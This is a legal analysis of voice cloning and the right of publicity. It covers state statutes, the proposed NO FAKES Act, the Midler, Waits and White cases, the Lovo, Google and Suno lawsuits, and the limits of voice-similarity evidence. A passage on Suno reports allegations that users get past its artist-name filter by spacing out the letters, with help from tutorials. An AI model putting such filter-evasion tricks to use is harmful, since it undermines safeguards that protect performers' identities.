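The common-law claim survives alongside the statute. In *Ross v. Roberts* (2013), a California appeals court explained that the legislature meant the statutory right, enacted in 1971, to complement the common-law right. Unlike the statute, the common-law claim does not require proof that the use was knowing. A claimant would normally plead both.

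### New York

New York enacted sections 50 and 51 in response to the Roberson case over flour posters. Section 50 makes certain unauthorised uses a crime, and section 51 lets a living person sue over the use of their name, portrait, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. The person need not be famous. But New York courts recognise no common-law right of publicity for the living, so a person whose claim falls outside the statute cannot bring a common-law publicity claim instead.

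Section 51 does not specify whether a synthetic voice is a person's "voice". In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims under sections 50 and 51 by two voice actors who alleged that a company had sold AI clones of their voices. The ruling helps claimants but does not bind New York's state courts.

The section, as quoted in Beebe's *Trademark Law* (2014), also allows the copyright owner of a sound recording to license or sell it if the person recorded has conferred that right in writing. A conference organiser with a signed release could therefore sell the recording of a talk. Because the rule refers to "that sound recording", it is a poor basis for selling new speech in the speaker's voice.

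The one-year limit for filing suit is the harshest feature of New York law. The year normally runs from first publication, even if the person doesn't know about it. Someone whose voice is sold under an invented name could easily lose her claim before she learns she has one.

### Tennessee and Illinois

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. It defines a voice as a sound that listeners can readily identify and attribute to a particular individual, whether it is the real voice or a simulation. There is therefore no question, as there was in *Midler* in California, about whether the statute covers imitations.

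The Act also applies outside advertising and sales. A person can be liable for publishing or otherwise making available someone's voice or likeness while knowing that the use was unauthorised. Separate provisions cover toolmakers. The Act sets no deadline for suing, and Tennessee generally allows one year for injuries to the person and three for injuries to property. The Act describes the right as property, which supports the longer period, but a cautious claimant would sue within a year.

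Illinois defines identity more broadly. Its Right of Publicity Act protects any attribute that identifies someone to an ordinary, reasonable viewer or listener, and the attributes it lists are only examples. Commercial users need written consent. Since January 2025 the Act has also covered digital replicas, which it defines partly by whether a reasonable person would believe that the voice or image is the individual's. In *Blair v. Nevada Landing Partnership* (2006), an Illinois appeals court applied a one-year time limit to a man's suit over a casino's use of his picture.

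### After death

Domicile matters even more once a person has died, because some states have recognised no publicity right for the dead. Marilyn Monroe died in Los Angeles in 1962, but her executors told the tax authorities that her home was in New York, and her estate avoided some California taxes as a result. When the owners of her publicity rights later relied on California's statute, a federal appeals court held them to the executors' claim that she lived in New York, in *Milton H. Greene Archives v. Marilyn Monroe LLC* (2012). They lost because New York recognised no publicity right for people who had died by then.

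New York created a postmortem right of publicity in section 50-f, which applies to people who died from May 2021 onwards. It protects professional performers and people whose identity had commercial value, if they were domiciled in the state when they died. The state amended the section again in December 2025, so an estate needs the current wording.

California also requires commercial value at the time of death or because of it. Tennessee and Illinois don't, so the planner's heirs would have a simpler case there. In California, they might point to Company A's own sales as evidence that her voice had commercial value. In 2024 California's legislature also passed AB 1836, which, according to the Assembly committee, gives the beneficiaries of dead celebrities a claim over digital replicas in audiovisual works and sound recordings.

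### The proposed federal right

A bill in Congress would add a national right to these state laws. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4591, would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. According to CMS's *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026), its sponsors introduced versions in 2023, 2024 and 2025, none of which became law. The Judiciary Committee replaced the wording of the 2026 bill before sending it to the full Senate, so summaries of earlier versions can mislead.

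The bill's definition of a digital replica is close to California's but also requires the replica to be newly created. It does not cover writing style, so a text clone falls outside the bill even if it imitates its subject perfectly.

People would be liable for making an unauthorised replica available to the public, even without a commercial purpose. They would also be liable for offering a product or service that is primarily designed to produce unauthorised replicas of a "specifically identified individual", that has little other commercial use, or that they promote for that purpose. Donaldson's summary refers to people who "produce or distribute" replicas, but the text does not penalise someone who generates a clone and keeps it private. In either case, defendants would be liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorised or wilfully avoided knowing. Labelling the replica as AI-generated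 would be no defence.

#### People who are not famous

Everyone has the right, but the committee added a limit that affects little-known people most. A defendant who publishes a replica is not liable if its resemblance to the claimant is "purely coincidental" and the claimant either has no public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value. A disclaimer does not count as evidence of coincidence.

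The limit makes sense for synthetic voices because a developer who generates a voice at random will sometimes produce one that sounds like a stranger in another state. Company A built its voice from the planner's recordings, so the resemblance is not a coincidence. She would still need evidence that the company used her recordings, and without its files she might have little beyond the resemblance.

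#### Licences and heirs

During a person's life, the right could be licensed but not sold outright, and creditors could not take it. A licence would have to be in writing, signed, and reasonably specific about the intended uses, and could last no more than ten years. A licence for someone under 18 would need court approval, could last no more than five years, and would end when they turned 18. Union agreements that address replicas would be exempt from these rules. A general release for a conference talk would probably not be specific enough.

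The right would last ten years after death. Heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing authorised public use in the last two years of each period. Under the amended text, a commercially available recording in which the person is readily identifiable counts as public use, so a singer's estate could renew easily. This would help the planner's estate less, unless a recording of her conference talk were on sale.

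#### Platforms and exclusions

Sites that host users' uploads would have to register an agent to receive complaints. To keep its protection from liability, a site that receives a valid notice would have to remove the material as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. It would also have to remove later uploads that match the removed file's digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from the file. The bill would impose no broader duty to monitor.

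The uploader can contest a removal with a sworn counter-notice, which needs a physical signature witnessed by a notary. Under the amended text, a platform that chooses to restore the material must wait at least 14 days, and must take it down again if the complainant sues. This differs from CMS's description, which says the platform must restore the material "within 14 days".

The exclusions cover news, documentary and biographical portrayals, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and fleeting uses. None applies to sexually explicit replicas, and a documentary loses its exclusion if it creates a false impression that the person took part.

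#### Effect on state law

The bill would displace state claims over digital replicas in "an expressive work", but it would preserve claims that existed under state statutes or common law on January 2, 2025. Donaldson cites the ELVIS Act as a law that would survive. California's common-law claim is also old enough to survive. The SB 1111 amendment came 20 months after the cut-off, so a defendant could argue that federal law displaces it for expressive works such as films. Whether SB 1111 created a new claim or only clarified an old one would then matter again.

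State statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas would survive whatever their date.

#### Where the bill stands

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on June 18, 2026, and it went on the Senate calendar on June 24. On September 30, Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz objected on free-speech grounds, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), although he had voted for the bill in committee. Chris Coons, a co-sponsor, said no other AI-related bill was as ready to pass.

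The objection blocked that attempt, but the bill can still pass by an ordinary vote. The House would also have to pass it, and the House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill when Donaldson wrote in June. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. Even if this one became law, it would take effect 180 days later and would not cover conduct before its enactment, so the planner cannot use it against anything the three parties have done so far.

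### If the planner lived in New York or Tennessee

In New York, the planner's claim against Company B would remain strong, because the company uses her name in trade without written consent. Her claim against Company A would depend on courts continuing to treat a clone as her "voice" and on her suing within a year of the product's launch. The satirist would face less legal risk than in California, where the common law can cover uses that bring a non-commercial advantage. Section 51 does not apply if the mock speech is not used for advertising or trade.

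Tennessee law would suit her better against Company A. The Act covers simulated voices, and she would have to show that listeners can attribute the voice to her, but not that her voice was famous or had ever earned money. Company B's use of her name to sell advice would fall under the Act's commercial provisions. The satirist would face more legal risk in Tennessee than in New York, because the Act also covers publishing an unauthorised voice without selling anything. He or she would have to rely on the Act's protection for satire and parody.

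## Show that listeners would recognise the person

The planner has to show that listeners would recognise the synthetic voice as hers, and Company A has made that harder by selling it under an invented name. Company B's chatbot carries her name, so it doesn't raise this problem. How much she must prove about the voice depends on the law she relies on. California's leading voice case concerned a deliberate imitation of a famous singer. New York's statute requires neither fame nor intent to imitate, but its courts still expect somebody to recognise the person.

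### Bette Midler and the Ford commercial

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam made television commercials for Ford's Lincoln Mercury cars. It wanted young professionals to feel nostalgic about college, so it set each commercial to a hit song of the 1970s. The agency tried to hire the original singers and used soundalikes when it could not get them.

An advertising agency wanted Bette Midler's version of "Do You Want to Dance" for a commercial. Her manager turned the agency down as soon as he learned it was for a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much like the record as she could. The agency had a licence to use the song, and the commercial did not use Midler's name or picture.

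After the broadcast, a number of people told Midler that the singer sounded exactly like her. Friends of Hedwig, the singer, thought they had heard Midler, and so did an entertainment manager with no connection to her. The trial judge compared the defendants' conduct to that of a thief but found no law against imitating a voice. The federal appeals court reversed that decision in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988).

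Judge John Noonan first concluded that California's statute, section 3344, did not help Midler. The statute covers the use of a person's voice, and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. He read "likeness" to mean a visual image, so it did not cover a vocal imitation.

The common law was more flexible because it protects identity, and a person can be identifiable without a name or a face. Noonan relied on *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (1974), in which a cigarette commercial used a photograph of a racing driver's car. The advertiser had changed the car's number and the driver's face was not visible, but some viewers recognised him from the car's distinctive markings. Noonan wrote that a voice is "as distinctive and personal as a face".

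The judge in *Midler* limited the ruling to sellers who deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. He expressly declined to hold that every imitation of a voice in advertising is unlawful. But his reasoning also applies to people who are not famous. To show that a voice reveals identity, he pointed out that we recognise a friend on the telephone after a few words. Such a person can use this argument to ask a court to extend *Midler*, but the decision itself does not cover them.

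Noonan also inferred that Midler's voice had value to the agency, because the agency had telephoned her manager to ask her to sing.

### Tom Waits and how famous is famous enough

Four years later the same appeals court had to decide how well known a singer must be. Frito-Lay's advertising agency, Tracy-Locke, wanted a radio commercial for a new Doritos flavour and was inspired by "Step Right Up", a Tom Waits song that parodies a salesman's patter. Waits has a gravelly voice and had publicly refused to do commercials. The agency found Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent years perfecting an imitation of Waits.

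At the recording session the agency's producer became worried and asked Carter to sound less like Waits, but nobody liked the result. The producer made a backup version with a different singer, and on the day of release an executive spoke to the agency's lawyer by phone for ten minutes. The lawyer warned that Waits might well sue, but thought he would lose because nobody owns a style of music. Frito-Lay chose Carter's version. Waits heard it while visiting a Los Angeles radio station in 1988, and sued.

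In *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992), the appeals court upheld a jury's verdict for Waits on the voice claim. Anyone may sing in a gravelly blues style, as the lawyer had said, but the jury found that the defendants had imitated Waits's voice.

The defendants had also wanted the judge to tell the jury that a singer is not widely known if only his own fans, or fans of one kind of music, recognise him. The appeals court thought this would leave too many singers unprotected. It called "well-known" a relative term and suggested that damages could reflect differences in fame.

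That helps a performer with a modest following but doesn't obviously help the planner. The jury in *Waits* had to find that a large number of people, across a relatively large area, knew the singer's voice. A few dozen colleagues and the regular audience at council meetings would not meet that standard.

### Vanna White's robot

*White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992) extended the idea of identity further. Samsung ran humorous advertisements suggesting that its products would still be working in the next century. One, for video recorders, showed a robot in a blonde wig, an evening gown and jewellery beside a letter board like the one on the television game show *Wheel of Fortune*, where Vanna White turned the letters. Samsung and its agency called it the "Vanna White" advertisement, but they had neither asked her permission nor paid her.

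The appeals court agreed with Samsung that a robot with mechanical features was not White's "likeness" under section 3344, but it allowed her common-law claim to go to a jury. Judge Alfred Goodwin reasoned that an advertiser can take someone's identity in many ways, and that if the law protected only a fixed list of features, advertisers would look for one not on the list.

Judge Arthur Alarcón dissented on this point, arguing that nobody could have mistaken the robot for White and that plenty of performers have blonde hair and wear gowns. In his view, viewers thought of her because of the game show set, which identified the show and the role she played on it. When the full court refused to rehear the case in 1993, Judge Alex Kozinski objected that the panel had made it unlawful for advertisers to "remind the public of a celebrity". He feared that such a broad right would take too much material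 away from later artists and parodists.

Alarcón's distinction between a person and a role matters for synthetic voices because a developer may want a friendly documentary narrator or a relaxed podcast host, and many people speak that way for a living. Under *White*, a claimant can use manner and context as evidence, but she still has to show that listeners think of her and not just of her job.

### Is a clone the person's voice?

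In *Midler*, it was easy to tell that the song did not use Midler's actual voice, because another singer, Ula Hedwig, had sung it. Company A used no imitator. It computed its product from recordings of the planner, so she can argue that it uses her actual voice, much as a retouched photograph still uses someone's face.

Company A can reply that the audio is new and is only a very good impression, because her clip just guided software trained on other people's speech. Two judges have described cloned voices in similar terms, though neither was interpreting the word "voice" in section 3344. Judge J. Paul Oetken, ruling on voice actors' copyright claims, treated their clones as new sounds that mimic the originals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described David Greene's claims against Google as the same as Midler's, "but with AI rather than a voice actor".

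Whether a clone counts as a star's own voice or as an imitation makes little difference to whether she has a claim, because *Midler* protects her against imitations. Someone unknown needs the clone to count as her own voice, because only the statute clearly protects people who aren't famous.

California's 2026 amendment removes most of this problem for sales from 2027. For earlier sales, the planner would have to argue that a clone is her voice or that the common law protects unknown people too. *Motschenbacher* and *White* support the second argument, since both depended on identity and neither concerned a singer. But both claimants were famous, one as a racing driver with an international reputation and the other as a television star.

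### Two actors who heard a familiar voice

*Lehrman v. Lovo* is the closest case to the planner's claim against Company A. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice-over actors in New York. In May 2020 an anonymous user of Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings and told him they were for internal academic research. Another user had paid Sage $400 to record what he called test scripts for radio advertisements, and had told her the recordings were for internal use only. The actors say that the first user was an employee of Lovo, which sells synthetic narration by subscription, and that the second was Lovo's co-founder.

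In July 2023 Lehrman and Sage heard a podcast episode with a synthetic narrator that sounded just like Lehrman. They allege that Lovo had been selling his cloned voice as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". Kyle Snow featured in Lovo's advertisements and seemed to be the default voice in its software. At an investor event, Lovo had played one of Sage's real recordings beside her clone to show how alike they were. When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo replied that it had made the two "fictitious characters" from the Fiverr recordings, that it had permission, and that sales were negligible.

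Lovo asked the court to dismiss the case, so the judge had to assume these allegations were true. In *Opinion and Order*, Oetken (2025) rejected most of the actors' copyright and trademark claims but allowed their claims under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law to proceed. He acknowledged that courts read the statute narrowly but rejected every objection Lovo raised to these claims.

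Section 50 of New York's law protects the voice of "any living person", and Oetken describes the 2021 legislation as a response to that limit. On his account, the legislature was extending protection to people the older law had left out. A company in Lovo's position can point out that section 50-f, which deals with digital replicas, covers only the dead, and this might suggest that the legislature chose to leave clones of the living alone. But if Oetken's account is right, the new section gives no reason to reduce the protection that living people already had.

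Selling the clones under invented names did not defeat the claims either. The statute lists "voice" separately from "name", so using a person's voice under another name can still violate it. Besides recognising the voices themselves, the actors alleged that friends and professional colleagues had found the podcast voice virtually identical to Lehrman's, and they filed declarations from people whose work involves noticing small differences between voices.

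New York's highest court had already accepted evidence of this kind about people with no public profile. In *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts* (1984), a company advertised a cellulite treatment in magazines with a photograph, taken from behind, of a woman and her young daughter bathing naked in a stream. The advertisement didn't show their faces or name them, but the woman's husband recognised them at once when he came across it. The court held that a jury could find them identifiable from features such as their hair, build and posture, even though almost none of the magazines' readers would have known who they were.

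It was also awkward for Lovo to deny the resemblance, because it had boasted in a marketing video that it cloned voices "to near perfection", including accent and mannerisms. Lovo had also admitted which recordings it used, so the actors did not have to analyse the sound to prove the source of the clones.

### David Greene and the NotebookLM host

Greene has to prove where the voice came from, because Google denies using his. NotebookLM is a Google product that answers questions about documents a user uploads. In September 2024 Google added a feature that turns the documents into a podcast-style conversation between a male and a female host. In *Complaint*, Greene (2026) alleges that the default male host has his tone, cadence and mannerisms, and that Google built it from recordings of his programmes. He says he learned of the resemblance from journalists and from people who had heard the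 same hosts in Spotify's end-of-year summaries for its listeners.

Google spokesperson José Castañeda says the NotebookLM voice is based on a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*.

Of two reviews that Greene quotes, the first is stronger evidence. In October 2024, a writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, remarked that the male voice "sounded eerily like" Greene. The writer was reviewing the product more than a year before the lawsuit and had no part in it, so the remark is good evidence that at least one listener thought of Greene without prompting. The second review, from a travel-industry site, noted "the flow and cadence of your typical NPR explainer". The quoted passage does not mention Greene. It suggests that the reviewer recognised a style of public radio, and Google could use it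 to make the same argument that Alarcón made about White.

The complaint also offers matched recordings. Greene's side uploaded extracts from two episodes of his podcast *Left, Right & Center* to NotebookLM and recorded its AI hosts discussing them, so listeners can compare Greene and the male AI host talking about the same events. Using the same subject matter makes comparison easier, but it may also make the speakers seem more alike than they would on unrelated subjects.

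Google argued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that *Midler* did not apply because no human being had mimicked Greene. Before returning the case to state court, Judge Charles Breyer replied that *Midler* rests on the imitation of a voice, whether by a person or a machine. He was deciding whether copyright law brought the case into federal court, and his view of California's tort law does not bind the state judge.

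A California judge has since overruled Google's demurrer, as Coats (2026) reported on October 29 in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*. The case can therefore continue on the assumption that Greene's allegations are true, but whether they are true is still undecided.

### What hiring an actor proves

Castañeda's statement, even if accurate, does not settle the matter, because Ula Hedwig was a paid professional too. If Google asked an actor to sound like Greene, or chose one because of the resemblance, the case would look much like *Midler*. If the actor used his own voice and nobody at Google had Greene in mind, it would be hard to call the result a deliberate imitation, however many listeners noticed a likeness. The actor has as much right as Greene to earn money from his natural voice.

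The useful evidence is therefore in Google's files: the casting brief, messages about which voices the team liked, the actor's unprocessed recordings, and a list of any other speech that went into the model. Comparing the host's voice with the actor's recordings would be especially informative. If the host sounded much more like Greene than like the actor, Google would have to explain why.

A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT with a voice called "Sky". Many people thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the film *Her*. Johansson said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her to provide a voice and that she had declined. Altman posted the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration. OpenAI withdrew Sky but said that the voice belonged to another actress, and *The Washington Post* reported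 that the company had cast that actress months before Altman approached Johansson. Altman's request and post, like the call to Midler's manager, suggest that OpenAI wanted a voice like Johansson's, but the earlier casting suggests that it did not choose Sky to imitate her.

NPR asked researchers at Arizona State University to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of them, but that leaves about 12 actresses who matched at least as well, and the software often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as closer matches than Johansson.

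### What a similarity score measures

Greene's forensic evidence needs the same caution. He hired a company that searches the internet for deepfakes, and it compared the NotebookLM host's voice with recordings of him from *Morning Edition* and *Left, Right & Center*. Greene reports a "confidence rating" of 53–60%, on a scale from −100% to 100%, that Google had used his voice to train the software. The company regards anything above 50% as relatively strong evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. It also compared the host with other NPR presenters and found little or no similarity. Its chief executive concluded that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice.

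The 53–60% figure is probably a cosine similarity multiplied by 100. The complaint refers to cosine similarity in describing the comparison with other presenters, and the range of the scale fits that measure. The figure does not mean that Greene is slightly more likely than not to be the source, because the scale goes down to −100% and a probability cannot be negative.

A cosine of 0.53 means the two voices' embeddings are about 58 degrees apart, and 0.60 means about 53 degrees. The cosine doesn't measure how many other people's voices would be equally close.

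To use the score as evidence about a source, an analyst has to know how often the tool gives such a score when the samples come from the same speaker, and how often it does so when they come from different speakers who sound broadly alike. Dividing the first frequency by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the score supports a common source. Suppose that 60% of same-speaker pairs score between 0.53 and 0.60, and that 2% of different-speaker pairs do. A score in that range is then 30 times as likely if the speaker is the same. If 20% of different-speaker pairs score in that range, the ratio falls to three.

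The company's 50% cut-off may rest on data of this sort, but Greene gives no error rate in the paragraph that describes the test. An error rate is necessary because two different people can score highly if they sound alike. When Barrington, Cooper and Farid paired similar-sounding strangers, the average score was 0.6, which is the top of Greene's range. Different tools use different scales, though, so that score cannot be applied directly to Greene's results.

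Comparing the host with other NPR presenters makes it less likely that the tool was responding only to a public-radio manner of speaking or to studio sound. But those presenters were not chosen for sounding like Greene, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the voice belongs to an actor who does. A better test would include hundreds of men of similar age and accent, recorded in similar conditions, along with the actor himself.

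The similarity score alone is also not enough to support the chief executive's conclusion, because it does not show how the voice was produced. A clone of Greene, a hired mimic and an actor with a naturally similar voice could all produce the same score.

### A hundred innocent matches

The size of the group being searched matters as much as the accuracy of the tool. Suppose that a tool wrongly matches only 1% of unrelated voices. If an investigator compares a synthetic voice with recordings of 10,000 people who had nothing to do with it, about 100 of them will match:

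10,000 × 0.01 = 100

If the group also includes the one real source, and the tool is certain to match that person, there will be about 101 matches, only one of them correct. If the investigator has no other reason to suspect anyone, each matching person has about a 1 in 101 (1%) chance of being the source. Although the tool is "99% accurate" on innocent voices, an accusation based on a match alone would almost always be wrong.

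The position changes if other evidence has already narrowed the field. Suppose the developer's download records show that the source must be one of ten people. Nine innocent people would produce 0.09 false matches on average, so a match now points to the right person about 92% of the time:

1 ÷ (1 + 0.09) ≈ 0.92

This calculation works only if the investigator chose the ten for a reason unrelated to how they sound. Greene went to the forensic company because listeners had told him the synthetic voice resembled his, and the tool would wrongly match people selected in that way much more often than 1% of the time. When millions of people hear a popular synthetic voice, some of them will know somebody who sounds like it, even if the developer has never heard of that person. A court should therefore not treat the score and the listeners' reports as independent evidence.

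### What listeners can and cannot tell

A court may give more weight to listeners than to software, because the question is whether people would recognise the person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested how reliable listeners are. The typical listener judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person 83% of the time, but made that judgement about two similar-sounding people only 11% of the time.

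The 83% figure is encouraging for a claimant, because even strangers could hear the connection. When listeners in another task had to say whether a clip was real or AI-generated, they correctly identified the AI clips only about 60% of the time. A defendant will therefore struggle to argue that everyone could tell the voice was synthetic.

The 11% helps the defence. If 50 people wrote to a claimant to say that a voice sounded like hers, the number would mean little without knowing how many others had heard it and noticed no resemblance. The experiment also tested a different skill from the one that matters in most cases. Its listeners heard both clips and knew they were comparing voices. A former colleague who hears an audiobook can compare it only with her memory of the planner's voice, but she knows that voice far better than any participant knew the voices in the study.

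A claimant can test whether people recognise her without prompting by arranging a kind of identity parade. Someone who doesn't know which voice is in dispute plays several synthetic voices, all reading the same text, to people who know her. Some of the voices should come from other women of similar age and accent. The listeners write down whether they recognise anyone, and "nobody" must be an acceptable answer. If most of them name the claimant for the same clip, that is much stronger evidence than a "yes" from people who were sent one recording and asked whether it sounds like her.

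### Company A's narration voice

Under New York law, the planner's claim against Company A would resemble Lehrman's. The company sells her cloned voice under a made-up name, and people who know her could testify that they recognise it. It would not matter that customers do not know who she is. She would have less evidence than Lehrman, because his professional colleagues spend their days listening to voices and Lovo had admitted where the clone came from.

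In California, she would fail the test in *Midler* as Noonan stated it, because she is neither a singer nor widely known. From 2027 she will mainly have to show that people can readily identify the voice as hers. The amendment does not specify which people. Under the same statute, a person is identifiable in a photograph if someone looking with the naked eye can reasonably determine that the person shown is the one complaining. That test does not require fame, so by analogy a court could accept identification by her colleagues. Company A would argue that "readily" requires recognition by a wider public.

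Proof that the company used her recordings would help establish both the source of the voice and the company's intention. A file named after her, a download record for the council video or a message praising her delivery would be stronger evidence than a similarity score. But such proof would not be enough by itself. If Company A had blended her embedding with those of four other speakers until no one who knew her could recognise her, she would have no right of publicity claim over the voice it sold, even though it had used her recordings.

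## Identify the act complained of and who is responsible

Even if listeners recognise the planner's voice, she has a claim only against someone who used it in a way the law covers, such as in a product or an advertisement. Several companies can handle a synthetic voice before an audience hears it, so she has to say which act she objects to and who did it.

Two cases against Facebook show why it matters who used a person's identity. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), the company turned users' "likes" into advertisements that showed their names and pictures to their friends. A federal judge in California let the users' publicity claim proceed, although they were not celebrities, because Facebook itself had put them in the advertisements. In *Cross v. Facebook* (2017), critics of a country rapper set up pages about him, and Facebook ran unrelated advertisements beside them. A California appeals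 court held that merely earning money from pages that other people wrote did not count as using the rapper's identity.

### Training on a recording

A claim about training alone is the hardest to win. Nobody hears the planner while a developer trains a speech model, so there is no audience to identify her. Similarly, an impressionist who practises at home with Bette Midler's records has not appropriated anything, and Midler sued only over the imitation of her voice in the commercial.

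The claim is also weaker because a one-hour conference talk would be about one part in six million of the speech used to train ZONOS3-Mini, and the model would sound the same without it. A developer in that position wanted speech in general and used the planner's because it was available.

Her argument is stronger if the training targeted her. California's common law covers any use of identity to the defendant's advantage, and a developer who fine-tunes a model on three hours of her talks wants to use her voice in particular. She could also argue that section 3344 applies because a model built to speak as she does is a product with her voice in it. But until the developer sells the model or plays its output, a court may treat the training as only preparation, and she would struggle to show any loss.

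Judges have had few chances to decide the point. In *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*, visual artists sued three companies involved in AI image generation. DeviantArt argued in its reply brief that copyright law pre-empted the publicity claims, that the artists had not stated such a claim anyway, and that the claims conflicted with the First Amendment. In 2023 a federal judge dismissed most of the lawsuit and told the artists to explain how each company had separately violated their publicity rights. FindLaw, writing about a later case against the music company Suno, noted that no court had decided whether state publicity and biometric laws apply to AI training and generated music.

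A claimant may not need a perfect example of imitation at the start of a case. In a copyright case against Suno, a judge let musicians proceed with a claim over its outputs although they had not identified any that were substantially similar to their own songs. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) explains that the musicians had offered other evidence, including 100 examples of outputs that imitated existing songs or artist identifiers. A publicity claimant could ask for similar leniency, but she would eventually need an output or a product in which somebody recognises her.

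### Offering, generating and publishing

Company A most clearly uses the planner's voice by offering it for sale as a product and advertising it with demonstration clips, so she does not have to wait for a customer to generate anything before complaining. Company B likewise uses her name by selling a chatbot under it.

Two parties take part in generating an output: the customer, who chooses the words, and the company, whose software produces the voice. A customer who makes a clip and never plays it to anyone does little harm to the person whose voice is imitated. A customer who sells an audiobook in that voice has used it in a product, and one who narrates a car advertisement with it has used it for advertising.

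Customers may not know whose voice they have bought, since Company A sells it under an invented name. California's Section 3344 requires a knowing use, so an unsuspecting customer has a good defence to a claim under it. New York's law requires knowledge only for punitive damages, so an innocent customer there could still have to pay compensation or stop distributing the audiobook.

A product that has no list of voices and accepts any name a user types is harder to classify. Suno's is the leading example.

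### The musicians' case against Suno

Suno's software turns a written prompt into a song. On August 31, 2026, the musicians Isbell, Lowery, Forsyth and Calle sued the company in Massachusetts, where it has its headquarters. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), they accuse Suno of building a product in which a musician's name works as a "retrieval key". A user who types "Guy Forsyth", the name of a Texan blues musician, gets a blues-rock song, a written description and a picture of a smoky room. The musicians invoke publicity laws across the country. In *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*, Music Business Worldwide counted 17 claims.

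The musicians allege that Suno uses a name such as "Jason Isbell" to produce a substitute for Isbell's records. They do not object to a streaming service using the name to lead listeners to those records, which is a sensible distinction because the service is selling Isbell's own work. They disclaim any ownership of a genre or style, and their case does not depend on Suno having reproduced a recording.

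Some of the musicians' side's examples recall the older voice cases. Typing "t o m w a i t s" produced a blues song in a voice that, they say, evokes Waits's famous growl. Typing "The Chicks", the name of a country group, produced layered female harmonies. They saved those vocals with a Suno feature for reusing voices, then used them to generate a sung version of Ford's advertising slogan.

They also argue that obscurity is no defence, because if a name works as a prompt, Suno itself has shown that the identity is useful. This would help people who aren't famous, but the argument is too broad. A model may respond to an unknown name by guessing, so a response doesn't show that the musician's identity was useful unless the name changed the result in a recognisable way.

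#### Suno's replies

On November 3, Suno asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*, Suno argued that artists' names are shorthand for genres, as when a producer asks a band for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". Suno said that its software replaces names with descriptive tags, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". It also relied on free speech and pre-emption. The Tokyo Ticker (2026), in *Your voice is not a genre*, relays three more arguments from the trade press: the prompt is the user's act, Suno's training data has no field for artists' names, and nobody can own a style.

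The argument about users is only partly convincing. The user picks the name, but Suno decides how its software responds. The software used to refuse such prompts and ask the user to change the tags. According to the musicians, it now often offers similar styles instead, and it misses names typed with spaces between the letters. They also say Suno pays commission to people whose online tutorials teach subscribers to get round the filter. If Suno knew of those tutorials and kept paying, it would be hard to call the result the user's act alone. But Suno could be trying to prevent such uses even if its filter sometimes fails.

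An experiment could test whether a musician's name is only shorthand for the tags that Suno says it substitutes. Someone could generate several hundred songs, half from the name and half from the tags, and ask fans who don't know which is which to name the artist. If fans did no better with the songs made from the name, that would support Suno's explanation. The musicians instead present selected examples, many of which show little beyond genre. For example, "Carly Simon" produced output that Suno labelled 1970s soft rock, which describes many singers.

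Other examples are harder to explain by genre because they include details that no list of pop styles contains. Typing "m i c h a e l j a c k s o n" produced songs called "Glovebox Moonwalk", with a white glove in the picture and both the glove and the moonwalk in the lyrics. These details suggest that the name got past the filter and that some part of the product linked it to Jackson. They don't prove that Suno stored his voice, because a language model trained only on text about him could have written the lyrics.

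Suno's point about metadata may be true, but a model can still learn to connect a name with a sound from titles or descriptions, without a field labeled "artist". The musicians allege that Suno paired recordings with names, but they acknowledge that outsiders cannot see its exact steps.

Suno has a stronger argument about style, especially with instrumentalists. Calle, a saxophonist, has played on more than 1,700 albums, and Suno responded to his name with Latin jazz featuring saxophone and a picture of palm trees. The musicians say that a player's musical persona can identify him as well as a voice does. *White v. Samsung* supports them in principle, since a robot in a wig was enough to evoke Vanna White. But if listeners hear only a competent Latin jazz saxophonist, the output does not identify Calle.

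#### A model trained on licensed music

On November 24 the musicians filed an amended complaint that added 16 plaintiffs, including The Chicks. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, reports that the new plaintiffs include living musicians from ten more states and the heirs of two dead musicians. Suno had argued that the four original plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they didn't live, or on behalf of the dead.

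The amended complaint also covers Suno's v6 model, released in September 2026. Suno says it built v6 from scratch using only music licensed from companies such as Warner Music Group and BMG. The musicians reply that a record label can license a recording but does not automatically own the performer's identity, just as the photographer who sold Abercrombie & Fitch a picture of surfers could not sell the surfers' consent. They point out in the original complaint that Warner's agreement with Suno lets artists opt in to the use of their names and voices, which would be unnecessary if the recording licence already covered them.

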